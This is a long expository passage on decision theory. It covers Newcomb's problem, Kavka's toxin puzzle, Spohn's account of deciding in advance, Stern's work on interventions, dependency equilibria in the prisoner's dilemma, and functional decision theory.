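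Another defence of one-boxing doesn't require the player to have decided before the prediction is made. Carl Hoefer, Christopher Viger and Daniel Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time and that a decision is an extended process. They compare it to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through even though the ball is already in the air. They think this coherence links the player's choice to the prediction through a common cause. A two-boxer might accept the comparison but reply that golfers follow through because they can't hit the ball well while planning to stop at impact. A golfer who could stop without spoiling the shot would lose nothing by stopping, and the two-boxer thinks he can likewise take both boxes without affecting the prediction.

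The timing objection therefore succeeds against the usual version of Newcomb's problem, at least for an agent who had no view beforehand. It doesn't affect the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision. It also doesn't affect someone who made up his mind when he read about the problem as a student, because a predictor who examines him years later can find the decision itself.

### Whether a decision binds

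Even someone who decided years ago can change his mind in front of the boxes. Kavka's reasoning about the toxin suggests that a rational person would do so, and that he therefore never really decided:

1. At noon, drinking the toxin will bring the man nothing except sickness.
2. He is rational, so at noon he won't drink it.
3. He knows this before midnight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that he is sure he won't do.
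5. So he can't form the intention, and the scientist's device won't find one.

Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would bring a reward. Intentions are like beliefs in this respect. A large prize for believing that the moon is made of cheese would give someone a reason to want the belief, but no reason to think it true. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) similarly concludes from both puzzles that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

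The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the second step. On his view, the man should ask at noon whether he does better by carrying out his plan than if he had never adopted it. Even allowing for the sickness, the plan leaves him $9,500 better off, so he should drink. McClennen's resolute agent also drinks, because he follows the plan that looked best at the start instead of assessing each later choice afresh.

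These defences compare the man with people who never formed the intention. By noon, however, he already has the reward, so he is choosing between $9,500 if he drinks and $10,000 if he avoids the sickness by not drinking. The figures support the claim that being resolute is the best policy, which Kavka could accept, but they don't show that drinking is the best act at noon.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has a more modest defence of keeping to plans. He argues that because people have limited time and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves, it is usually reasonable for them not to reconsider what they have already decided. Spohn cites him to support the idea that people can decide long before they act. But Bratman doesn't think the stability of intentions justifies drinking the toxin, because the man can foresee that he would regret it.

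For Spohn, a decision excludes even the thought that one might reconsider. The man therefore never asks at noon whether to drink, and Spohn doesn't try to find him a reason to. This is a reasonable account of what the scientist is paying for, but it can't establish whether anyone is capable of such a decision.

Readers of Spohn's article have argued online about whether people can make decisions in advance. One objected that they can't, because a past self can't force a later one to do anything. He compared an old resolution to advice from a close friend, which one is free to ignore, as people do when they swear to wash the dishes tomorrow. Another reader answered with a short computer program that looks up each problem in its memory, returns the stored decision if it finds one, and deliberates only if it doesn't. The critic replied that he had been talking about humans. A third reader said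 that he often does things because he decided on them earlier, whatever he feels like at the time, and that he had recently completed a hundred miles this way despite his fatigue.

The program shows that a binding decision is coherent and that commitment depends on timing. If the program stores "one box" before the predictor reads its memory, she finds the entry and fills the box. If it is first given the problem afterwards, she finds no entry but can still foresee that it will use its ordinary routine. If that routine evaluates acts by their effects, the program will take both boxes and get $1,000.

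The third reader also thought that the toxin puzzle contradicts itself, because detecting the man's intention requires that he can settle at midnight what he will do at noon, while the argument against drinking requires that he can't. But the device only has to detect whether he has the intention at midnight. If Kavka is right, no rational person has it, and a device that works perfectly will report that it is absent.

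People don't need unbreakable resolve to profit from an early decision. Suppose that the predictor forecasts final acts with 99% accuracy, including changes of mind, and that an agent who decides early on one box has a probability s of keeping to it. He can then expect

1,000,000 × (0.01 + 0.98 × s) + 1,000 × (1 − s) = 11,000 + 979,000 × s.

Someone who decides to take both boxes and does so can expect $11,000. A person who keeps only half his resolutions can expect $489,500 more than that if he resolves to take only one box. He isn't fully decided in Spohn's sense, but he gets about half the benefit.

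If Kavka is right, s is 0 for a rational agent who knows himself well. This follows only if a rational agent must reassess every act when the time comes to perform it, which defenders of resolute choice deny. The commitment objection shows that Spohn's agent must have an ability that many people have to some degree, and that Spohn hasn't argued that using it at the boxes is rational. It doesn't show that his graph is impossible. Spohn relies on the agent not raising the question of whether using the ability is rational.

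### Knowing what one has decided

Spohn's agent is certain of his decision state when he decides. According to the screening-off objection, an agent with this certainty reaches Eells's conclusion even from Spohn's graph, because his act gives him no further evidence about the prediction.

Spohn removes the certainty to get the smaller model that the agent uses to choose. He says this model still contains everything relevant to the decision, because it lacks only the agent's belief about his own state, which has no effect on which act is best.

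Irrelevance would be a good reason to delete an act credence, which plays no role in the calculation. But if an agent has decided to take one box, deleting his knowledge of that decision lowers the value of taking both from $991,000 to $11,000. This reverses his ranking of the two options, so the deleted belief must have been relevant.

A better reason for deleting it is that an agent who is still choosing can't use his decision as a premise, because he would have to know the answer before working it out. He has to compare what each possible decision would lead to. Eells's agent can avoid this circularity if he knows only his beliefs and desires. But then a predictor who also foresees how he will reason from them knows more than he does, and his act may still be evidence about her prediction. Spohn can't quite say that the agent calculates before he knows his decision, because Spohn's model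 places both at the moment of decision. He could say instead that the basis for a decision excludes what the agent learns by making it.

This justifies the deletion while the agent is deciding. Later, in front of the boxes, he knows what he decided. If he repeats the calculation with that knowledge, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so Spohn's argument works only if he doesn't repeat it. The screening-off objection therefore has little force of its own against an early decision. It matters only if the agent may reopen the question, and that is the commitment objection.

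### Where the choice enters the graph

In 1994 the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a different way to see the dispute between EDT and CDT. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, they think everyone should use EDT's formula, with ordinary conditional probabilities. On their view, supporters of EDT and CDT disagree about whether choosing an act is an intervention, not about what makes a choice rational.

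An intervention is a cause from outside the graph that sets one variable. It affects the other variables only through that one and is independent of everything that the variable doesn't cause. A doctor who assigns patients to a drug by tossing a coin intervenes on who takes it. When patients choose for themselves, those who take the drug may already be sicker. The coin toss removes that correlation, so any difference beyond chance between those who take the drug and those who don't is due to the drug.

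One-boxing is correlated with the million because the two have a common cause. If somebody intervenes to make the agent take one box, the probability of the million doesn't change. If that probability is 0.5, EDT's formula gives $500,000 for intervening to take one box and $501,000 for intervening to take both, so EDT agrees with CDT in recommending both. An agent who thinks his choice isn't an intervention should use the predictor's record in the ordinary way and take one box.

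Meek and Glymour discuss interventions on acts, but their idea can also be applied to Spohn's decision node. If the agent's free choice is an intervention on that node, it changes both the act and the prediction. In Eells's graph, it changes only the act, because the prediction depends on something earlier.

| Where the free choice enters | Spohn's graph | Eells's graph |
|---|---|---|
| At the act | Both boxes | Both boxes |
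| At the decision | One box | Both boxes |
| At the hidden cause | (no such variable) | One box |

One-boxing is better when the choice acts on whatever the predictor responds to, or on a cause of it. Everyone in this dispute could accept the table, but they disagree about which cell describes a person standing in front of the boxes.

Spohn writes the probability of a decision d, an act a and a forecast f as P(d) × P(a | d) × P(f | d). A two-boxer thinks he controls the middle factor, so he can act as he likes whatever he has decided. Spohn's agent controls P(d), and his act and the forecast both follow from it. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford similarly trace the paradox to two ways of factoring one joint probability. One-boxers use P(choice) × P(forecast | choice), and two-boxers use P(forecast) × P(choice | forecast). Any joint distribution can be factored both ways, so the factorings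 themselves don't conflict. The conflict comes from further claims about which factor the agent is free to set, which the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify.

Judea Pearl thinks that agents should always regard themselves as intervening on their acts. This matches our experience of choosing, since a person facing the boxes feels that he could choose either option. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock recommends using causal models to make explicit both the structure of a problem and the question someone is asking about it. By this standard, "What should I do?" is incomplete until we know which variable the answer should set.

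### Choices that may not be interventions

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, mentions Spohn as an exception among causal decision theorists because he recommends taking one box. Stern's own argument for one-boxing doesn't require the decision to cause the prediction. He imagines a predictor who is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. Nothing outside the causal graph can then set the agent's act, since otherwise some act would fail to match its prediction. So the agent can't intervene on her act. Stern thinks she still has a decision to make, because she doesn't know what she will do and can settle it by deliberating. She should take one box, because only that choice is compatible with her getting the million.

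This argument also applies if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent can't control the weather, so she can't make the predictor err. Stern says she should use EDT's expected payoffs, which are $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both.

An agent might also be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. Let C be her credence that it is, and let her average the two calculations accordingly. Two-boxing is $1,000 better if she is intervening and $899,000 worse if she isn't, so she should take both boxes only if

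1,000 × C > 899,000 × (1 − C),

which means that C must be above 899/900, or about 0.9989. A two-boxer has to be almost certain that his choice comes from outside the causes the predictor relies on. Many people who reject one-boxing as superstitious probably haven't considered how confident they are of this.

However, Stern rejects simple averaging because it counts correlations that have nothing to do with the choice. His example is Moriah, who wants to colour her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows it has no influence on her intention. An unusual obsession with Halloween also leads children to have yellow skin, and gets them ostracised at school. This obsession may be influencing Moriah's intention. If she averages, she gives some weight to fatigue, which is clearly a mistake.

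Stern therefore applies the calculation to the agent's intention. For each causal hypothesis about her situation, the agent asks how good things would be if she formed the intention. She then averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks the hypothesis is. Fatigue no longer counts in the calculation because none of her hypotheses links it to her intention, but ostracism still may.

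Stern and Spohn both evaluate something that comes before the act, but they treat the causes of that earlier state differently. Moriah can't cure her obsession by leaving her skin alone, so for Spohn the obsession gives her no reason to leave it alone. For Stern the obsession can count as a reason, because her intention may be evidence of it. Stern acknowledges that his theory also challenges the consensus about the smoking gene. If the gene influences a person's intention to smoke, the intention is evidence of a risk to her lungs, and his formula counts this evidence against forming the intention.

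Later work questions whether modelling choices as interventions can make EDT's formula give CDT's answers. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern examines the causal Markov condition, which is supposed to guarantee this. The condition doesn't make an intervention independent of everything it doesn't cause if the agent already has evidence about something the intervention will affect. Newcomb's problem itself raises a further difficulty. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that it is unclear whether causal graphs give a decision-maker any reason to treat her interventions as irrelevant to what they don't cause.

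Uncertainty about objective chances can produce this problem. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses, and the million is independent of her intervention under each of them.

| | Chance that she intervenes to take one box | Chance of the million |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Intervening to take one box is evidence for hypothesis 2, so if she does this, the probability of the million is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If she intervenes to take both boxes, it is 0.44. EDT's formula then gives an expected payoff of $560,000 for one box and $441,000 for both, even though she is certain that she is intervening and that her choice doesn't affect the money.

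The agent can recover CDT's answer by calculating each act's expected payoff under each hypothesis and averaging the results with her present credences, which gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. But this is Lewis's method. If she needs it, CDT and EDT do differ in how they value acts, and Meek and Glymour's reconciliation is incomplete.

Schwarz, in *IDT again*, raises a difficulty for the two-boxer as well. An intervention has to come from outside the graph, but someone facing a very good predictor should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides, so her decision can hardly come from outside. Schwarz concludes that even the interventionist version of CDT seems to recommend acting on merely evidential correlations in such cases, so he doubts that causal models are the right tool for decision theory. His point supports Spohn's view that the decision belongs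 inside the graph. It doesn't show that the decision causes the prediction, since a decision that merely shares a cause with the prediction would be just as foreseeable.

### Whether the theory is still causal

Taking one box doesn't cause anybody to put money in it, even if we call the backward arrow a form of causal dependence. Spohn's theory therefore isn't quite CDT as usually defined.

Spohn's theory isn't EDT in disguise either. Suppose that an agent decided years ago to take only the opaque box, and the predictor filled it. When he reaches the boxes, something he didn't foresee, perhaps a blow to the head, makes him lose his resolve, and he must decide again. This new decision comes after the prediction and can't influence it. By Spohn's own method he should now draw the late graph and take both boxes, just as the man who makes up his mind at noon should leave the toxin. An ordinary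 causal theorist would give him the same advice. Spohn and the causal theorist disagree about the agent whose resolve is intact, because Spohn denies that this agent has any new decision to make.

The theory also inherits at least one of CDT's difficulties. In one of Egan's counterexamples, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He wants them dead unless he is one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose that a genetic condition causes both psychopathy and the decision to press, and that he thinks it 1% likely that he has it. Suppose also that the psychopaths' deaths are worth 10 to him and his own death −100. Because the condition comes before his decision, Spohn's method removes its link with the act. Pressing is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and not pressing is worth 0, so under Spohn's theory he should press. Most philosophers think that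 he shouldn't, because pressing would show that he is about to die. Under both EDT and Stern's theory, he shouldn't press.

Spohn's theory is best described as CDT applied to decisions. A causal theorist can accept it for an agent who decides before the predictor examines him, if the theorist also accepts that a person can make a decision and not reopen it. If the agent first hears of the boxes after the examination and has no earlier decision to act on, Spohn's theory gives him the same reason to take both boxes as ordinary CDT does.

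## Two agents who model their decisions: the prisoner's dilemma

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has nothing at stake except being right. If she had interests of her own, and she and the agent each tried to foresee what the other would do, they would be in something like the prisoner's dilemma. In this well-known story, the police hold two suspects, Ann and Bob, in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. They choose once and cannot communicate. Spohn uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

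| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### A Newcomb problem with two sides

Ann gains 1 by defecting, whatever Bob does. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability p, then under CDT cooperating is worth 2 × p and defecting is worth 2 × p + 1. This is the same calculation as for the boxes in Newcomb's problem, but with smaller numbers. The extra 1 replaces the thousand dollars, and Bob's cooperation, which is worth 2 to her, replaces the million.

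Now suppose that Ann and Bob are very alike, and that each thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r. Ann's choice doesn't influence Bob's, but it is evidence of what he will do. EDT's formula then gives

V(cooperate) = 2 × r
V(defect) = 3 × (1 − r) + 1 × r = 3 − 2 × r.

Cooperating is better when r is above 0.75. If r is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. This threshold for how closely the players must resemble each other is much higher than the 0.5005 accuracy the predictor needed in Newcomb's problem, because the gain from defecting is half the value of the other player's cooperation, whereas a thousand dollars is only a thousandth of a million.

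Some philosophers argue for cooperation directly from the players' similarity. They appeal to a "mirror principle", that people in the same situation act in the same way. Ann and Bob will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and they both prefer mutual cooperation. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. Mutual defection also fits the principle, so the principle doesn't show that cooperating is rational. It is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

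### Entangled decisions

Spohn wants to explain the correlation causally. He gives each player a decision node, as he did for the single agent, and connects the two:

- Ann's decision ↔ Bob's decision
- Ann's decision → Ann's act
- Bob's decision → Bob's act

Neither act influences the other, but the acts can be correlated because the decisions behind them are connected. Spohn reads the double arrow as shorthand for an exchange over time, in which the players' states of mind have time to affect each other, rather than as a causal loop. He calls such decisions entangled.

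It is less clear how people in separate cells could affect each other. In the undated manuscript *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus suggest that the suspects may have committed crimes together for years, and formed beliefs during that time that they needn't give up in prison. In 2003 Spohn made the stronger claim that players should see their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated, because they both understand what rationality requires of them. He conceded that this part of his account may be mysterious.

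A shared past makes a correlation between Ann's and Bob's decisions plausible, but it may be the wrong kind of correlation for Spohn's argument. If their years together merely made them similar, those years are like the hidden cause in Eells's graph. Ann's present decision is then evidence about Bob's but doesn't affect it, so CDT applied to decisions recommends defecting. For Spohn's argument to work, her decision must have influenced Bob before he settled his own, which raises the same timing problem as a late decision in front of the boxes.

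### What a dependency equilibrium is

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of acts, or of probabilities for acts, that gives no player a reason to do something else. Dependency equilibria are Spohn's version for players whose acts may be correlated. To see how they differ from the usual kinds, let P be a joint probability distribution over what Ann and Bob do. Let a be an act that Ann may perform according to P, let a′ be any alternative, and let each sum run over Bob's acts b. The requirements for Ann are:

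- Nash equilibrium: Σ P(b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b) × u(a′, b), with the players' acts independent
- Correlated equilibrium: Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) × u(a′, b)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

Bob must meet the corresponding requirement.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in 1974. They can be described using a mediator who draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only his or her own part. If the mediator tells Ann to do a, she learns something about what Bob was told. She then asks whether she would do better to disobey. She uses the same beliefs about Bob's act to evaluate both options, just as an agent who applies Jeffrey's test uses the same beliefs about whether the million is there to evaluate both choices. In a dependency equilibrium, her beliefs about Bob's act change with the act she is considering,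 as they do under EDT.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, because a player gets 1 more by defecting whenever the other player is equally likely to cooperate either way. A mediator can help in other games. In a version of Hawk and Dove that Spohn discusses, two gentle players get 6 each and two aggressive players get nothing. When an aggressive player meets a gentle one, the aggressive player gets 7 and the gentle one gets 2. The highest payoff that both players can receive equally is about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

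If Ann is certain to cooperate, P(b | defect) is undefined, so Spohn approaches certainty through ever smaller positive probabilities, as in Newcomb's problem. His official definition says that P is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that meets three conditions:

1. Every distribution in the sequence gives every pair of acts a positive probability.
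2. The sequence converges to P.
3. For every act a that has positive probability under P, and every alternative a′, the limit of Σ Pₙ(b | a) × u(a, b) is at least as great as the limit of Σ Pₙ(b | a′) × u(a′, b). The same holds for Bob.

### Cooperation and defection as equilibria

To show that mutual cooperation meets this definition, let e be a small positive number. Give mutual defection a probability of e, give each of the two outcomes with a lone defector e², and give mutual cooperation the rest. A player who defects is then much more likely to meet a defector than a cooperator. The values are

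cooperate: 2 × (1 − e − 2e²) / (1 − e − e²)
defect: (e + 3e²) / (e + e²) = (1 + 3e) / (1 + e).

| e | Probability that both cooperate | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.978 | 1.182 |
| 0.01 | 0.9898 | 1.9998 | 1.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.998998 | 1.999998 | 1.002 |

As e shrinks, mutual cooperation approaches certainty, the value of cooperating tends to 2, and the value of defecting tends to 1. Neither player would do better by defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

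Mutual defection also satisfies Spohn's equilibrium condition. Suppose each player cooperates with probability e, independently of the other. Cooperating is then worth 2e, and defecting is worth 1 + 2e. As e approaches 0, these values approach 0 and 1. Two players who model their decisions as Spohn recommends can therefore both defect.

There are many equilibria between these two. In one, both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each is the lone defector with probability 0.125. Each player then matches the other 75% of the time, which is the break-even point, so cooperating and defecting are both worth 1.5. In other equilibria, the players have different expected payoffs. For example, if mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Ann's defecting alone each have a probability of one third, Ann expects 2 and Bob expects 1, whether they cooperate or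 defect.

### Too many equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proves that any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if each player likes it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Some other dependency equilibria are much worse. In Bach or Stravinsky, a couple want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, and they get nothing if they go separately. In one dependency equilibrium of this game, they always go to different concerts, and each thinks that if they had chosen the other concert, their partner would have switched too.

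Spohn cites Selten and Leopold, who treat Newcomb's problem as a game. The agent's payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the predictor gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. One-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one are both dependency equilibria. Strangely, so is two-boxing with a full box, the outcome worth $1,001,000, even though the predictor is wrong. She has no reason to change her forecast if she believes that a forecast of two-boxing would also have been wrong.

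The limit in the definition helps explain why the concept is so permissive, since the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Suppose Ann and Bob are both certain to cooperate, and we approach this certainty with independent mistakes instead of matching ones. Defecting is then worth nearly 3, so Ann should defect. Both sequences converge to the same distribution, so Ann can't infer from the fact that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium what to believe about Bob's choice if she defects, and what she should do depends on that belief.

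Spohn selects mutual cooperation because no other dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is better for either player. When a game has several such equilibria, he refers to bargaining theory. A critic in his 2003 dialogue objects that the players seem to choose their beliefs to get a higher expected payoff. Spohn replies that these beliefs follow from the players' belief in each other's rationality. But two players who expect each other to defect can also regard each other as rational, so believing in each other's rationality doesn't lead players to cooperate unless they have a further reason to expect the best equilibrium.

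### What the later work proved

Dependency equilibria became a main subject of the project that began in 2019. The University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* page lists Gerard Rothfus and Mantas Radzvilas as collaborators and the mathematicians Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels as associates.

Spohn and colleagues extend the definition to any finite number of players. They prove that players will be in a dependency equilibrium if they know the game, know that everyone maximises conditional expected utility, know one another's entangled beliefs, and know that everyone knows these things. They also describe two classes of step-by-step belief revision, similar to Skyrms's deliberation, that can end in a dependency equilibrium if they settle down. These results show that the concept is about as well founded as Nash equilibrium for players who already evaluate acts by conditional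 expected utility, but they don't give a two-boxer any reason to evaluate acts that way.

*Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) studies the shape of the set of dependency equilibria. Multiplying out the fractions in the definition gives polynomial equations, whose solutions form the so-called Spohn variety. Games whose payoffs have no special coincidences have only finitely many Nash equilibria, but with two players and two acts each, the variety for such a game is a curve, and the dependency equilibria on it form at most two arcs. With three players and two acts each, the variety has four dimensions. These results make the problem of selecting an equilibrium precise, but the theorems cover only distributions that give every outcome a positive probability, so they leave out the case where both players are certain to cooperate.

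Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, add the missing cases with a slightly different definition. They require the values of a player's acts to be equal in the limit, but let the approximating sequence contain numbers that are not probabilities. They prove that every Nash equilibrium lies on the Spohn variety and, without special coincidences in the payoffs, is also a dependency equilibrium. Their definition also admits the two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player cooperates. Spohn's definition excludes these because the lone cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) returns to Spohn's definition and proves that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two acts each is a dependency equilibrium.

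Other papers restrict or extend Spohn's concept of dependency equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria that fall between Nash and dependency equilibria, in which a graph specifies which players' acts may depend on which others'. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adapts the definition to players who lack some information about one another, and applies it to a version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning agents and shows that its equilibrium concept includes Spohn's when the agents have a device that correlates their acts.

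### Breaking the entanglement

Even if Ann's decision is entangled with Bob's, she may be able to reconsider once his is settled. If he has settled on cooperating, she would then get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Bob can reason in the same way, and if they both defect, they get 1 each. Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all". In the toxin puzzle, a person who reconsiders risks losing his own reward, but Ann seems to harm only Bob by reconsidering.

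How much she risks depends on whether Bob's decision responds to her willingness to break away. Suppose he would otherwise cooperate, but with probability t he detects her plan and defects. Breaking away is then worth 3 × (1 − t) + 1 × t = 3 − 2 × t, which is more than 2 whenever t is below 0.5. She therefore has good reason to stay entangled with someone who is likely to detect her plan, but not with someone who merely resembles her.

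Spohn replies that people may be able to make joint commitments that neither can rationally violate, but he doesn't show that Ann and Bob have made one. Earlier in the same article he says that full rationality demands cooperation, whereas in the dialogue he insists only that cooperation is one rational option. By 2007 Spohn says the players are free to break the entanglement and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate.

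The weaker claim is enough for his original purpose, which was to explain cooperation when the game is repeated a known number of times. As with the hundred days of boxes, the standard argument for defecting works backwards from the last round, so it can't begin if cooperating is a rational option there. But the weaker claim doesn't determine what Ann should do in a single round. She can choose differently from Bob only if her reasoning can differ from his, which is doubtful if they both run the same decision procedure.

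## Choosing the output of one's own decision procedure

If Ann and Bob run the same decision procedure on the same information, they will reach the same answer, just as two working calculators will give the same result for 6,288 + 1,048. Ann may then have a reason to cooperate even if her decision has no causal effect on Bob's. She can compare what would happen if their shared procedure returned "cooperate" with what would happen if it returned "defect".

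The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, built a decision theory on this question. A timeless agent treats his decision as the output of an abstract computation. He works out how good the world would be for each answer the computation might return, and returns the best one. If a predictor simulated him yesterday, the same computation ran in her simulation, so the answer he imagines changes in both places. (If the simulation was conscious, he might also wonder whether he is in it.)

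*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT), and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. In an example from the 2017 paper, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, rather than the $1,000 each that two CDT agents get by defecting.

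### The formula and where it mentions itself

An FDT agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G of what depends on what, and some observations x. Let V be the value of the outcome and E its expected value. The rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)].

Here "do" means setting one variable and updating only the variables that depend on it. CDT uses almost the same formula, but a CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision procedure.

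The left side of the formula names a calculation, and the same name appears in quotation marks on the right. The quoted name refers to a variable in the agent's model, which stands for the result of the calculation she is now doing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this self-reference harmless because she needs only the variable, not its value. In the same way, a student can write "let n be the answer to this problem" before knowing n. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build a data structure containing an accurate description of itself.

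Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time because she has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. When the agent imagines its procedure giving a different answer, it also imagines her predicting that answer. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of only $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

She can foresee this result, so she is already fairly sure that the opaque box is full, but that doesn't tempt her to take both. Under Jeffrey's test, she would stay just as confident while she considered switching, so taking both would look worth $991,000. As an FDT agent, she has to imagine that her procedure returned "both boxes" in order to imagine taking both, and the opaque box would then probably be empty. Repeating the calculation doesn't change her answer.

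### Genes, lesions and an honest blackmailer

EDT gives the same figures as FDT for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories differ about the smoking gene. Whether an agent has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision, so an FDT agent treats the gene as fixed when she imagines deciding differently. Yudkowsky uses a version with chewing gum, in which a gene causes both a liking for gum and fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects against the abscesses.

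| | Chews gum | Avoids gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum is evidence that the agent has the harmful gene, but it lowers the risk of death whether or not the agent has it. If everyone who reasons as the agent does avoided gum, avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more of them would die. A timeless agent therefore chews gum.

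Yudkowsky and Soares work out a smoking case in which a lesion takes the place of the gene. People with the lesion enjoy smoking and get fatal cancer 99% of the time, while other people get it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and survival 1,000,000. The lesion changes what people want, so it also changes which procedure they run. Let p be the agent's probability that she has it, and suppose for simplicity that people without it don't smoke. If she is working out what the procedure with the lesion's preferences should return, the values are

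smoke: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000
abstain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000.

Smoking is better by p × 1,000, because the agent's answer affects what she does only if she has the lesion. The calculation works only if she doesn't know whether she enjoys smoking, which is odd. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help EDT. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

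Once she has the letter, paying would mean that there are no termites, and refusing would mean that there are. Under EDT she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. Under FDT she compares what her procedure might return whenever a letter arrives. Let t be the probability of termites. Her expected losses are

pay: 1,000,000 × t + 1,000 × (1 − t)
refuse: 1,000,000 × t.

The FDT agent's answer affects the circumstances in which she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay. A CDT agent also refuses. FDT thus gives the same recommendation as CDT in the termite case and as EDT in Newcomb's problem.

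### A mathematical fact in place of a mental event

Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's 2012 article among earlier work that resembles theirs. Spohn's theory and FDT both add a node upstream of the act and the prediction, and both give taking one box an expected value of $990,000. But Spohn's node is an event in the agent's mind, which happens at a certain time and has effects, while FDT's node is the value of a mathematical function, which does not happen at any time or cause anything.

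| | Spohn | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the added node stands for | The agent's decision | What the agent's procedure returns |
| Why the prediction matches it | The decision causes the prediction | The predictor works out the same function |
| Advice to someone who first decides after the prediction | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| What happens if the agent recalculates in front of the boxes | He may switch to both | She gets the same answer |

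The third row shows FDT's main advantage in the usual version of the problem. If a man first hears of the boxes after the prediction, he had made no decision for the predictor to detect. But the answer his decision procedure gives to this problem was the same then, just as 17 × 24 was 408 before he multiplied it out. If the predictor worked out that answer, it doesn't matter that the man works it out later.

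But FDT needs a relation that Spohn's theory doesn't. A decision can cause a reading on a brain scanner in the ordinary way, but no signal travels from a fact of arithmetic to a calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function, and they call this relation subjunctive dependence. They treat causal dependence as a special case. Coincidence doesn't count, so if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. A causal theorist who accepts that decisions have effects can adopt Spohn's theory, but would have to accept a new kind of dependence to adopt FDT.

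### What would follow if the function returned something else

If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it returned "both boxes" is like supposing that 17 × 24 is 409. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

On the standard account, from Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is automatically true. So if the function cannot return "both boxes", then "if the function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is true, and so is "if the function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full". To value taking both boxes at $11,000, an agent needs the first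 conditional to be true and the second to be false.

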